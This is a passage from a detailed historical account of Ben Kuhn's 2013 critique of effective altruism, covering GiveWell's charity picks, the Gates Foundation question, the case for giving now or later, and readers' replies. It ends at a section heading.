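# Ben Kuhn's 2013 essay "A Critique of Effective Altruism"

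## The essay and the movement it addressed in 2013

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reason to find and do what helps others most, and the movement built on that idea. On 2 December 2013 Ben Kuhn, an undergraduate who ran Harvard's effective altruism group, published *A critique of effective altruism* (Kuhn, 2013). He approved of the movement's principles but argued that effective altruists were failing to use them to reach beliefs that were both correct and non-obvious. As far as he knew, nobody inside the movement had yet written a substantial critique of it.

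### The movement in late 2013

In 2013, effective altruism was so new that its members could remember when it had no name. In *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, an October op-ed for Harvard's student newspaper, Kuhn (2013) described the past few years as a chance to watch a social movement being born. His December essay listed roughly four principles of the movement: altruism, maximization (looking for the option that does the most good), egalitarianism (giving equal weight to people wherever they live) and consequentialism (judging actions by their results). These principles led effective altruists to prefer helping people in poor countries, where money goes further, and to want evidence that a program worked. Many also favored "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job and donating a large part of the salary, because they thought the donations could do more good than the donor could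 by working at a charity.

Much of the movement's organized activity came out of Oxford. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can there in 2009. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and its staff published a list of recommended charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to give career advice, and it did much to popularize earning to give. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the legal parent of both organizations.

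GiveWell, the American charity evaluator, was older and separate. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked in finance, founded it in 2007 (*The Harvard Crimson*, 2015). It strongly influenced where effective altruists gave. GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities in 2013, including $5 million in matching funds from Good Ventures, the foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell and Good Ventures had announced their partnership in June 2012 (*Timeline of effective altruism*).

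Some people in the movement advocated for other causes, including animal welfare and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But a newcomer who asked where to send money would mostly have heard about malaria nets, deworming pills and cash for poor households. GiveWell also had a second research program, GiveWell Labs, which had a much wider remit and accounted for another $0.90 million of tracked donations that year. In a comment on GiveWell's blog the day Kuhn's essay appeared, Peter Hurford pointed out that Labs had been running for more than two years and took up most of the staff's time, but had produced no recommendation for individual donors.

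### How GiveWell chose, and what was on its list

GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2013) describes how GiveWell chose the charities it recommended. The staff first looked for types of program with strong evidence, such as deworming, and then for charities that ran them. They invited eligible charities to take part in a long review. For each charity, the staff read internal budgets and monitoring reports, checked the independent literature, and talked to the charity's people. They also visited the strongest candidates' work in the field. They examined what the charity did, what evidence showed that its activities happened and worked as intended, how much good it did per dollar, and what it would do with more money, which GiveWell calls "room for more funding". After recommending a charity, the staff kept following it and published both good and bad news about it.

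GiveWell's search covered only programs that serve the global poor, so groups working on existential risk were not eligible. GiveWell was fairly open about this, describing its picks as the best opportunities it knew of to help low-income people with relatively high confidence and over a relatively short time. Readers who thought the list identified the best use of a donation anywhere were inferring more than GiveWell had claimed.

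On 2 December 2013, GiveWell's list of top charities was one day old. Giving What We Can's *A good weekend for a top charity!* (2013), dated 3 December, places its release on "this Sunday", which was 1 December. GiveWell (2013) declined to rank the three charities on the list. Instead, it gave each a "minimum target", a sum it especially wanted that charity to raise before donors sent more to the others.

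| Charity | What it did | Minimum target | GiveWell's best guess at cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly | Gave cash to very poor people in Kenya and Uganda | $2.5 million | The baseline |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) | Supported treatment for parasitic worms in sub-Saharan Africa | $1 million | 2 to 3 times cash |
| Deworm the World Initiative | Advised and lobbied governments on deworming children | $2 million | 1.5 to 3 times cash, before a multiplier of about 3 for the government money it influenced |

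GiveDirectly ranked last of GiveWell's three top charities on estimated cost-effectiveness, meaning the good done per dollar. It was still the most popular choice among GiveWell's staff and, helped by the Good Ventures match, received about 60% of the money GiveWell tracked to its top charities that year. The staff thought it had the most direct and robust case because it was the only one of the three with a randomized trial of its own program, and donors could trace their money to a poor household in few steps. SCI looked the most cost-effective, but GiveWell had just learned of major limitations in the studies it had relied on as evidence of SCI's impact.

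GiveWell's staff openly acknowledged how uncertain the estimates were. One of them, presumably Elie Hassenfeld (another reader called him Elie), commented under the announcement that he had run the model twice, once with assumptions favorable to deworming and unfavorable to cash, and once with the reverse. He considered all the inputs reasonable, yet his estimates for deworming varied by a factor of about 300 for Deworm the World and 20 for SCI. He was ignoring these estimates when deciding where to give.

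Kuhn's essay, published within a day or so of that announcement, does not discuss this doubt. Kuhn credits effective altruists with "extraordinary rigor" in their charity recommendations and complains that they are much less careful elsewhere. He does not argue that cost-effectiveness estimates are overconfident, though people sometimes remember the essay that way. Steinhardt (2014) criticized overconfident claims a month later in *Another Critique of Effective Altruism*.

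Kuhn makes a small factual error when he calls the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, "GiveWell's top charity". AMF had held that position since late 2011, and GiveWell's *Top charities* (2012) suggested that donors give it 70% of their money, with 20% for GiveDirectly and 10% for SCI. But GiveWell withdrew the recommendation on 26 November 2013, a date inferred from Giving What We Can's *Thought the question of the most effective charity was settled?* (2013).

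GiveWell withdrew its recommendation of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) because of concerns about its room for more funding. According to GiveWell's *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status*, the recommendation had brought AMF $10.6 million, most of which it had not managed to spend. Before it became the top pick, its largest distribution had been 270,000 nets, run with a nonprofit partner. It now had enough money for about 4 million nets, and distributing that many meant negotiating with national governments, some of which seemed to prefer larger funders with lighter reporting demands. AMF disagreed with significant parts of this account and said it could hand out every net it could buy if it were willing to tolerate high rates of theft. GiveWell stressed that it still thought well of AMF and would probably recommend it again once the money was committed. Giving What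 We Can looked into the same question and kept AMF on its own list, as its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) reported on 12 December.

Kuhn most likely wrote the passage before the change and did not revise it. His other remark about the list, that "all three" top charities work in global health, fits the old list as well as the new one, though it is imprecise for both because each includes GiveDirectly, which gives out cash. "Global poverty" would have been accurate without changing Kuhn's point about the choice of cause.

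Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell analyst, noticed that two of the three charities GiveWell was recommending had been the top picks in 2010 of Giving What We Can, which had chosen them through a very different process. Surprised, he asked how much GiveWell's deep investigation had added. Hurford wondered whether GiveWell was putting too much effort into depth. Members of the movement were therefore already asking in public whether it was applying its rigor in the right place, but their questions were about charities within one cause, while Kuhn would ask about the choice between causes.

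### Kuhn and the hypothetical apostasy

Kuhn first heard the ideas behind effective altruism in high school, at a talk by Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that people in rich countries have a duty to give to the distant poor. Kuhn and his friends initially dismissed Singer as a hypocrite because he did not live in a cardboard box. A later essay on efficient charity by the blogger Scott Alexander led Kuhn to GiveWell. In his first year at Harvard, he started going to local meetups of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, where people put him in touch with a student group called Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. Almost everyone else in the group soon left, and Kuhn became president. The group later renamed itself Harvard Effective Altruism.

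Running the group largely meant recruiting. In *Thoughts on outreach*, Kuhn writes that during his two years as co-president he had hoped it would grow by word of mouth, but it did not. In *Student group notes #6*, he reports that a "philanthropy fellowship" did work. Students applied for a series of talks and dinners with invited speakers, and ran a fundraiser whose takings an anonymous donor had agreed to match. Kuhn, who raises concerns in the essay about what growth does to a movement, was therefore himself responsible for making it grow.

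Kuhn took the form of the essay from *Write your hypothetical apostasy*, a post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom published on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on 21 February 2009. Bostrom (2009) starts from a common situation in which a person has promoted a view for a while and has become good at refuting objections to it. The person grows more confident with each refutation and never seriously reconsiders the view.

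The remedy in *Write your hypothetical apostasy* is a writing exercise. The writer imagines that the world will end unless he or she can write a single page that convinces a jury that the cherished view is mistaken, or at least seriously incomplete. The jury consists of the writer's earlier selves, such as the writer of a year ago. It believes that the writer has taken a bribe, so claiming to be older and wiser will not help. The page has to persuade by its arguments alone, and the jurors already hold the view and know its usual defenses. Bostrom adds that nobody else ever needs to see the page.

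Kuhn departed from these instructions in ways that probably shaped the result. He wrote far more than a page, and he wrote it for publication, addressing members of a movement he belonged to and intended to stay in. A private apostasy can be harsh without social consequences for the writer, but Kuhn had to persuade people who might take offense. He anticipated this, warning effective altruist readers that the tone might make them defensive and suggesting that they imagine the movement was a friend's and ask how that friend should change their mind.

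### From draft to published versions

In notes to the LessWrong version of *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn explains that he set out to write an apostasy but decided that more plausible and moderate criticisms would be more productive. He softened the draft before publishing it but kept two paragraphs from the earlier stage. In them he says that the critical tone is an attempt to get "in character" and that the apostasy is "purely hypothetical", but also that he agrees with some of the critiques to varying extents. Readers therefore can't be entirely sure whether a given claim was Kuhn's considered opinion in December 2013 or a line he thought a good critic would take.

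Much of the material came from other people, whom Kuhn names. Will Eden had recently mentioned Bostrom's exercise to him. Michael Vassar, Aaron Tucker and Andrew Rettek inspired various points, and Tucker and John Sturm read an advance draft. The essay also quotes a long passage by Sturm, who had helped get the Harvard group into working order, on the excuses effective altruists make for themselves, and a passage by Tucker comparing the movement with communism.

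Vassar's part is harder to trace. He had been president of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and did not associate himself with effective altruism. In the LessWrong discussion, Kuhn called him a much better qualified outside critic than those who had published so far, one of whom was the chief executive of a GiveWell competitor. Kuhn wrote the essay partly because of the "abysmal quality" of such critiques. Vassar preferred to spend his time on other things, so Kuhn wrote up several of the arguments himself, filtered through his own reading of what he called Vassar's "sometimes oracular remarks", and said Vassar was free to disown the result.

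Kuhn first posted the essay on his own blog. The first comment, from a reader called Vaniver, was long and critical. Kuhn thanked him, realized that the blog's comment system couldn't handle a real discussion, and cross-posted the essay to LessWrong, where he also hoped to get outside perspectives. This happened quickly, and a full-length reply on LessWrong is timestamped 7:18 UTC on 2 December, or 2:18 a.m. at Harvard. After Vaniver, the researcher Carl Shulman and others objected that the essay was too mild to count as an apostasy, Kuhn added the notes conceding the point.

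A third copy is on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, with the same notes and a link back to LessWrong. A mirror of that copy dates it to 3 December 2013, before the Forum launched. *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* gave the launch date as 10 September and promised archived content from effective-altruism.com. The EA Forum (2023) puts the launch in 2014 and traces the site's first content to a group blog that ran from 2012. Kuhn's essay was most likely imported with that older material and kept its original date. The argument is the same in all three versions and only the notes differ. A stored copy of the blog version lacks them, so someone who reads the essay there would see it presented as a hypothetical apostasy and would not learn that Kuhn had stopped thinking of it as one.

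## Kuhn's case that effective altruists stop thinking too early

Kuhn begins with people who say they are trying to improve the world but are "pretending to try." They feel social pressure to do good, search their memory for something that does good, and go with whatever comes up first. Kuhn uses himself as an example: for a while he planned to write software that could check informally written mathematical proofs, so that higher math could reach far more students. The plan drew on programming and higher math, the two things he was best at. The software might well have helped people, but he had not compared it with anything else he could do.

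"Actually trying" means looking at the things that improve the world, working out which does the most good, and doing that. Kuhn claims only to have come closer to this when running the Harvard group. He thought he was a comparatively bad leader and didn't much enjoy the work, but he had concluded that it did a lot of good if he worked hard at it.

Kuhn thinks effective altruists have noticed this distinction and assume that noticing it is enough. He calls what many of them do "pretending to actually try". In a later interview with Pablo Stafforini, he explained the phrase using PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds meant to pump water in poor countries while children played on them. They won celebrity endorsements and a lot of money, but turned out to be expensive, inefficient and prone to breaking. A donor who wants to look good to the general public might back PlayPumps. Kuhn doubted that effective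 altruists ever would, but he thought many of them still wanted to look good to each other. He grants that trying to impress this stricter audience probably leads to much more good per dollar, but objects that people stop searching once the audience is satisfied.

Kuhn argues that effective altruists satisfice, meaning they take an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A member finds several actions that don't obviously conflict with the movement's principles and picks one for an unrelated reason, such as which is most pleasant. The member may then justify the choice through motivated cognition, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. When many members do this, the movement's shared beliefs depend partly on taste and social pressure, and new evidence is less likely to change them. Kuhn calls this "epistemic inertia". He expects it to get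 worse as the movement grows, because large movements spread their ideas socially and people who join for social reasons take longer to change their minds. The mechanism is plausible, but Kuhn supports it with examples and impressions, not measurements.

### Choosing a cause by its data

Kuhn's main example of stopping too early is the choice of cause. He says GiveWell recommended global poverty because it was the only cause with enough data to say anything very useful about, not because GiveWell had found that money does the most good there.

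A cause can have good data for reasons unrelated to its importance. Researchers can give deworming pills to children at some schools and not others, then compare the children, but nobody can run a trial on preventing human extinction. In the LessWrong discussion, Kuhn said he should probably have included a section on measurability bias, the habit of favoring options because their effects are easy to measure.

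Kuhn names existential risk, vegetarian advocacy and open borders as rival causes. He says that "heuristic but less rigorous arguments" suggest they could do more good per dollar, but he doesn't state or cite those arguments. The usual ones are that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, that persuading one person to give up meat spares many animals cheaply, and that workers from poor countries can earn several times as much by moving to rich ones.

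Seven months before the essay, in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Holden Karnofsky reported that the best-proven interventions could often attract major funders. This supports Kuhn's argument, because donors who select for strong data will tend to choose causes that others already fund. But Karnofsky also found funding for risks that supposedly sounded too far-fetched for ordinary donors. Asteroid detection was receiving tens of millions of dollars. US government spending on biodefense had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget, according to a foundation that worked on the problem. Karnofsky concluded that the only way to learn whether a cause is neglected is to find out who is working on it. Kuhn's argument shows that ranking global health first had not been justified, but ranking another cause first would have required that kind of research.

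Some of this work was already under way. A reader from 80,000 Hours replied on LessWrong that the organization was about to publish a list of recommended causes that did not put global health at the top, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism was about to hire a full-time researcher on the question. Kuhn answered that this strengthened his point, and asked why the movement's members were already giving to global health if its own researchers thought the question was open.

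### Giving now or waiting

Kuhn thought many donors should hold on to their money. In his account, researchers may discover better opportunities than the ones donors know about, which favors waiting, but donors may also use up the best known opportunities and have to move to the next best, which favors giving now. He believed that discovery was happening faster and saw no sign that this would change soon, especially since the field was so new.

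The essay contains no mathematics, but the condition for waiting can be reconstructed. Compare a dollar given today with a dollar given in, say, five years, and let:

- *D* be the factor by which research improves the best known opportunity in that time (more than 1 if it finds something better);
- *E* be the factor by which using up opportunities reduces it (1 or less);
- *R* be the growth of the invested dollar;
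- *S* be the chance that the donor still gives it;
- *B* be the extra value of acting early, for instance because a healthy child earns more later or because the gift inspires other donors (1 if there is none).

Waiting does more good when

*R* × *S* × *D* × *E* > *B*.

Kuhn mainly discusses *D* and *E*. A made-up example shows how much the other terms matter. Suppose research has a probability *q* of finding an option twice as good as today's best within five years, and that if it fails, the best option left will be half as good as today's. With the other factors at 1, waiting is better if 2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 1, which requires *q* to exceed one third. If acting early makes a gift 50% more valuable, *q* has to exceed two thirds.

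Kuhn does address one part of *B*, the value of setting an example. He proposes a donor-advised fund, an account into which donors irrevocably pay money for charity and choose the recipients later. This also raises *S*, because donors can't take the money back, though they could still choose a poor charity. It seemed "perverse" to him to make a point about finding the best thing to do and doing it by giving to a charity one doesn't believe in. On LessWrong, a reader objected that donations show outsiders that a movement is more than people talking on the internet, and that a fund is much harder to explain. Kuhn accepted that donations had some value of this kind but thought the next dollar would do more elsewhere.

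Waiting also needs a stopping point. Elsewhere in the same discussion, a reader imagined a paperclip-making machine that never makes any paperclips because it always calculates that improving its methods first is better. Another reader replied that the returns to improvement eventually shrink. They shrink for donors too, so Kuhn's case depends on the field being young, with large discoveries still to come.

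Days earlier, GiveWell had dropped AMF, the best opportunity known, for lack of room for more funding. This complicated his claim that people were discovering good opportunities faster than they ran out. But GiveWell expected the shortage to be temporary, and a temporary shortage is a reason to wait. GiveWell acted on similar reasoning in 2021. Devex, a news site on international development, reported that GiveWell would hold back $110 million of at least $500 million it expected to raise, because it couldn't find enough programs that were at least five to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. GiveDirectly objected that more than 700 million people lived in extreme poverty and that it made little sense to strain to find uses for $500 million. They disagreed largely about *E*, or how much worse the next option is once donors have funded the best ones.

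### Why not give to the Gates Foundation?

Kuhn's most concrete challenge is to ask why effective altruists shouldn't give their money to the Gates Foundation, which he describes as focused on effectiveness and backed by $60 billion. He cites 80,000 Hours for the claim that its vaccine programs had probably saved over 6 million lives. Since the foundation had spent a relatively small part of its endowment, he reasons, it must be saving lives more cheaply than the charities effective altruists recommended.

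The figure of 6 million lives probably comes from Herper's 2011 *Forbes* article, *With Vaccines, Bill Gates Changes The World Again*. Neatorama's *Bill Gates Changes The World Again* (2011) gives a breakdown totaling about 5.8 million, including 3.4 million lives saved by hepatitis B vaccine and 1.2 million by measles vaccine. Hepatitis B kills mostly through liver disease in adulthood, so more than half of the deaths prevented would have occurred decades later. Bed nets mainly save young children, so comparing them with vaccines by number of lives saved favors the vaccines.

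Readers disputed the cost in the comments under the EA Forum copy of the essay. One said that the foundation had spent almost $30 billion, much of it on vaccines, and guessed that saving a life had cost $1,000 to $2,000, or at least the high hundreds, which was in the same range as the estimates for AMF. Another replied that in 2010 the foundation had promised to "more than double" its vaccine spending, to $10 billion by 2020. This reader reasoned that spending before the promise must have been under $5 billion, and put the cost per life saved in the mid-to-high hundreds of dollars, about three times better than AMF.

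Neither reader allowed for the other organizations that paid for the vaccines. GAVI, the alliance that finances vaccination in poor countries, received 76% of its money from governments and 18% from the Gates Foundation, according to GiveWell. If that split held for all the foundation's vaccine work, which is only a rough assumption, the foundation's $5 billion would be part of a total of about $28 billion.

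| What the calculation counts | Money | Cost per life, for 6 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the foundation had spent | $30 billion | $5,000 |
| Its vaccine spending only | Under $5 billion | Under about $830 |
| Vaccine spending by all funders, at GAVI's ratio | About $28 billion | About $4,600 |

The right figure depends on what the governments would have done without the Gates Foundation. If the foundation persuaded them to pay, it deserves credit for part of their spending, and the lower figure is more accurate. If they would have paid anyway, the foundation's share of the lives saved is much smaller.

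Even a correct figure would be an average over past spending, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* explains that past averages overstate the effect of new money when returns diminish. A vaccine program might save its first million children for $800 each in towns with clinics, then spend $5,000 each in remote villages. And a foundation with tens of billions in reserve has presumably already funded the grants it considers best, so a small gift would pay for a grant it ranks lower or sit in the endowment. The same reasoning counts against AMF as of late 2013, when an extra dollar would mostly have added to its unspent funds.

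Individual donors also faced a practical problem. GiveWell (2009) had found that the Gates Foundation pointed them to a database of more than 5,000 grants, with far too little information to choose between the recipients.

Kuhn's other, harder question was why the foundation had not funded AMF itself, given that malaria was one of its main areas. He thought incompetence was an implausible answer. He also borrowed a warning from financial markets that a trader who can't say what advantage they have over everyone else is probably the one losing money. Effective altruists usually said their advantage was caring about results, and Kuhn replied that other people care about results too.

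Karnofsky had given a partial answer in May. He had expected good stories to determine where charitable money went, but he found many well-informed and analytical people at the large foundations and raised his estimate of how efficiently they worked. He also came to believe that choosing causes strategically was extremely rare in philanthropy, "perhaps even nonexistent". He claimed this strategic choice as GiveWell's advantage, but AMF worked in a cause Gates had already chosen. In the comments, Brian Tomasik added that he would expect charity to be less efficient than finance because donors have no common unit of good.

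In its account of AMF's troubles, GiveWell found a sizable worldwide shortage of nets and reported that several countries had asked AMF to fill gaps that other funders had left. So the need was real, though this doesn't explain why other funders hadn't met it. GiveWell had also noticed that organizations work with a particular funder to write detailed proposals for it, and that large funders rarely choose among finished projects. A small charity with its own way of working doesn't fit easily into that process.

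A later post, *Room for more funding*, which thanks Kuhn for his comments, lists other possible motives. A large foundation may not want a charity to pile up reserves or depend on it alone. It may also leave proven work to cautious small donors and spend its own money on riskier projects. For example, the post says Gates funded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative heavily, then stopped because others would pay now that its effectiveness was established. By the post's arithmetic, a $5 net for each of Africa's billion people would cost $5 billion every two years, against Gates's endowment of $42.9 billion. These motives are the post's speculation, but Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, discusses similar advice from GiveWell, which recommended that a major funder sometimes not fill its charities' funding gaps completely, for fear of driving away other donors.

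In Cameroon, other funders filled a gap that AMF had left open, but about three years late. In 2013, AMF considered paying for between 2 and 12 million nets there but gave priority to other countries. According to GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution*, the government and the Global Fund eventually paid for a distribution planned for mid-2016. Malaria cases rose in 2015, and an expert GiveWell consulted thought the likely cause was old nets that nobody had replaced.

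The question was still open in 2024. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) announces a $197,000 grant to find out why other funders had not already paid for its top charities' work. GiveWell called this a "major uncertainty". It was cutting its estimate of the impact of nets in Uganda by about 32% to allow for funders who might have paid anyway, and it thought the right cut could easily be anywhere from 14% to 58%. Kuhn was right that effective altruists needed a better account of why the funding gaps existed, although the Gates figures he used don't show that the gaps were imaginary.

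### Rigor, motives and growth

Kuhn argued that effective altruists also stopped thinking too early about decisions other than where to donate. They chose charities carefully, but they chose careers, decided when to give, and chose between direct work and advocacy largely by intuition. The reader from 80,000 Hours answered that people were using the best analysis available, and that more of it existed for charities. Kuhn replied that he doubted anyone would be donating to global health if it had been as poorly understood as these other matters. This is one of his better points, because someone can lose more impact by choosing the wrong career than by choosing the wrong one of two good charities.

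Population ethics is the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. It bears on how bad extinction would be compared with deaths today, and Kuhn thought effective altruists had made little progress on it. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had written a doctoral thesis on such questions, disagreed that the movement had neglected them. He thought it would learn more from basic fact-finding, such as finding out who was already working on a given problem.

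Kuhn also argues that effective altruists should have worried about why nobody had thought of their idea earlier, since people usually think of simple, correct ideas soon after it becomes possible to do so. Instead, he says, they seemed smug. Readers offered explanations he had not considered, including that effective altruism needed the internet, good trial data and a very unequal world, and that its parts are ancient and only the combination is new.

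On psychology, Kuhn relies on Sturm, who suspected that having children would be a big ethical mistake for him but wanted them anyway. When people asked, Sturm found it easier to say that children would make him happier and more productive, though he didn't believe it. Kuhn adds the example of an effective altruist who wants to write poetry. The poet may sincerely come to believe that poetry is the best way to spread effective altruism, or may knowingly ask friends for utilitarian arguments for writing it. A more honest poet admits that they couldn't bear to work in finance. Kuhn finds the last response arguably defensible but objects that the movement's norms don't rule out the others. He argues that members who never have to tell reasons from excuses will get worse at it.

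Kuhn compares effective altruism to communism. Tucker points out that Marx also attacked people who tried to help without thinking about what would help, and that his followers failed even though they had capable planners and whole countries to work with. This shows that good intentions and planning aren't enough, but it is only one comparison, and communists governed by force while effective altruists gave away their own money. A LessWrong reader suggested a comparison to Rotary, whose million members had raised about a billion dollars to fight polio in a decade. That comparison would raise different worries, such as members doing each other favors.

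Kuhn also thought that effective altruists were too alike, since most were white, well-off, analytically minded and from rich countries. He thought they were too quick to dismiss the charge that they imposed Western ideas of the good on others. A reader offered the example of India's devadasis, women who were dedicated to a deity and trained in music and dance, many of whom probably also did sex work. The reader said they had high status until British reformers, who saw only prostitution, suppressed the institution and left the women poorer and easier to exploit. Kuhn said this was the kind of misjudgment he had in mind.

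Kuhn cited the movement's Facebook group as evidence that growth was already doing harm, because newcomers who had not absorbed its standards were lowering the quality of discussion. The reader from 80,000 Hours thought this was almost unavoidable and not very important, since serious work happened elsewhere.

### Self-awareness and the missing critics

Kuhn sums up his case as three failures. Effective altruists settle for whatever doesn't obviously conflict with their principles. They have no good norms against motivated cognition when those principles are demanding. And they neglect questions about being a successful movement, such as how a group reasons and what became of earlier movements. He thinks fixing the third failure would fix the other two, because a movement that examined itself would notice them. So he proposes adding self-awareness to the movement's four principles. Without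 it, he writes, the movement "won't help me achieve any more good than I could individually".

Self-awareness might not do so much. Kuhn himself argues that effective altruists learned to recognize pretending and went on doing it. A group could likewise learn to talk about its blind spots without correcting them, and the proposal includes no procedure, such as regular outside reviews, that would make this harder.

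Kuhn's strongest claim about the group is that its lack of internal critics is "a huge red flag" and a sign that many members held their beliefs for social reasons, not as a result of seeking the truth. The lack of critics supports this only if it would be less likely in a group that did seek the truth. The movement was a few years old and its members were mostly busy building organizations, so it might have had few critics either way. Beckstead said that many people knew about the problems and had chosen to work on other things.

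Critics inside the movement had already challenged particular beliefs, and some organizations had responded. In December 2012, Giving What We Can published "Some general concerns about GiveWell", a post linked by the development policy blog Devpolicy (2013). Karnofsky's post on market efficiency questioned GiveWell's founding assumptions. Kuhn had written in an earlier post that large donors seemed to fund most proven programs, and that skilled people might do more good by working on the problems directly than by earning to give. In the comments, a reader called Will, evidently MacAskill, replied that 80,000 Hours had been trying to broaden its message since November 2011 for those reasons. In *Replaceability in altruism*, published in August 2013, Kuhn (2013) again doubted the value of giving to charities like GiveWell's, because a well-run charity with good evidence would probably find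 funding anyway. Kuhn was probably the first of these critics to put the objections together and blame the movement's habits of thought.

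## Replies that the essay was too mild, too demanding or aimed at the wrong faults

Most readers liked the essay, and some of them thought that counted against it, because an apostasy that believers enjoy reading probably hasn't threatened their beliefs.

### Criticism that asks for more of the same

On Kuhn's blog, Vaniver called the post a "we need two Stalins!" sort of apostasy. The phrase comes from the blogger Scott Alexander and describes a critic under a dictatorship who complains only that the country needs more of the dictator. It fits Kuhn fairly well, since he accepts all four of the movement's principles and objects that members don't follow them far enough. Vaniver also thought Kuhn's remedy was self-serving if Kuhn was good at introspection. And he asked whether Kuhn was judging the Facebook group by how rigorous he found the conversation or by how much money people gave because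 of it.

Vaniver suggested a different exercise. Kuhn should imagine looking back in ten years and seeing his advocacy as a huge waste of time, then explain what had gone wrong. Vaniver offered some answers of his own:

- Disagreement about population ethics might keep effective altruists from agreeing on causes. GiveWell would then become a slightly better Charity Navigator, a rating service that leaves the choice of cause to the donor.
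- Utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being, might prove unworkable once someone tried a large project with it and ran into problems of measurement.
- People might care too little about strangers to sustain a broad movement.
- Criticizing other people's charities as inefficient might put them off giving. Vaniver doubted that this would be fatal: if half as many people gave and their money did ten times as much good, the total would still be five times higher.

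A commenter on LessWrong repeated the charge about Stalins. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* attributes another sentence from the same comment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and works on the dangers of advanced AI, so he was almost certainly the commenter. He liked the phrase "pretending to actually try", but thought it described a huge improvement on pretending to try. He agreed with much of the essay and thought that it wouldn't kill effective altruism even if it were all correct, and that a critic would have to start making false claims to do that. Kuhn replied that, judging by the overwhelmingly favorable response, the essay was two-Stalins criticism whatever he had intended. He decided to spend more time on things that, unlike writing, didn't bring him steady approval.

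Carl Shulman, who said he supported the movement, sketched a harsher critique by listing ways effective altruism could leave the world worse off, which he called speculative. Bed nets might increase population growth and lower average income and education, which could make humanity worse at handling its long-run future. Idealists might spend their careers earning money for easily measured programs when they could have done something better. If the movement misjudged how much different minds matter, such as those of ants and people, it might pursue terrible policies. It might also identify extremely important problems but put the public off them through fanaticism or incompetence.

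Kuhn answered that he had looked for the best critique, not the fiercest, and had weighed how bad each problem would be against how plausible it was. He admitted he might have unconsciously favored problems that a small change of direction could solve, and gave measurability bias as an example of what he had left out. Another reader thought the section on causes already covered this bias, but suspected the bias was the main reason for poor choices of cause.

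Kuhn's rule doesn't clearly favor his own list. Suppose a flaw wastes a fifth of the good a movement would do and is 50% likely to be real. Its score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A failure that turned all the expected good into equal harm would be a loss of twice the expected good, so it would reach the same score at a probability of 5%. One reader argued similarly, without numbers, that Shulman's scenarios made the better critique because they were almost as likely as Kuhn's and far more destructive.

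Another reader warned that people who need this exercise can't trust their own sense of what is plausible. Again with invented numbers, a believer might think the failure only 1% likely but allow a 20% chance of having badly misjudged the question, in which case the true probability might be 25%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8%, and most of that comes from the chance of having misjudged. So Kuhn probably should have given more space to severe scenarios, even ones he found hard to believe.

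### In defense of pretending

Kuhn saw pretending to actually try as a failure, but Diego Caleiro and the researcher Katja Grace defended it on LessWrong. Caleiro wrote a long post about this point alone within hours of the essay. He summarized his case in a comment on Kuhn's blog, saying that pretending to try is quite likely good for the movement overall. Grace made a similar argument on 23 December.

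Grace argues that communities are good at changing how people behave, because members watch each other and want to fit in. The actions that spread this way will mostly be visible ones, and many will look like pretending. If the movement discouraged these actions, she thinks, it would lose them, and most members would not start searching for the best possible action instead. She grants that someone who really tries will do better than someone who pretends, but she doesn't think a community can turn all its members into people who really try. Even those who took Kuhn's criticism to heart would be responding to social pressure, so they would mostly end up pretending better.

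Grace instead wants members to keep raising the standard by naming concrete things that a person who really tried would do. People could once appear to be trying by giving some money to charity. After critics had pointed out often enough that this didn't achieve what donors said they wanted, donors had to do more to convince others and themselves.

Kuhn and Grace disagree less than they seem to, because Kuhn also granted that a stricter audience does some good. He worried that people stop searching once they have satisfied it. Grace's approach therefore depends on someone continuing to look for faults, and she doesn't explain what would motivate that person. It also favors visible actions, such as donating to a recommended charity, over less visible work, such as spending a year investigating an idea and correctly concluding that it won't work. A commenter on Grace's post added that one way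 to really try is to oppose how the community does things while remaining part of it, but couldn't think of a good way to encourage this.

John Sturm's contribution to Kuhn's essay offers some support for a less demanding standard. Sturm says that asking someone to be a less lazy effective altruist can help them do better at something they already want to do. Where they aren't willing, as Sturm wasn't when it came to children, the same request pushes them either to do more than they want or to admit that they are "bad". A movement that openly accepted partial commitment would give people less reason to invent excuses, which was one of the problems Kuhn wanted to solve.

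### What should people stop doing?

Nick Beckstead was not persuaded by the argument that a movement has a problem and should therefore do more to fix it. He thought a critic would do better to point to something people were already spending time on and say that they should have done less of it. Beckstead was spending much of his time on research, advocacy and helping to improve 80,000 Hours. He had considered writing posts about mistakes that effective altruists commonly make, and he agreed that they would help, but he was hesitant to give up his other work to write them.

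Kuhn meets this standard when he discusses donations, because he tells donors to stop giving to global health for now and suggests a donor-advised fund instead. His call for more self-awareness falls short of it. He wants effective altruists to study their psychology and the history of earlier movements, but he doesn't say who should do this or what they should give up to make time for it. But Beckstead leaves the decision to the people whose judgment Kuhn was questioning, and a group with bad habits of thought would probably undervalue time spent examining those habits.

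One reader accused Beckstead of something similar. This reader had spent many hours in a park explaining some of the same criticisms to him and thought the time had been wasted, because Beckstead wanted to engage with disagreement but didn't. Beckstead recalled that he had not heard most of the essay's criticisms from this reader, and he offered to hear more.

### Steinhardt's list of faults

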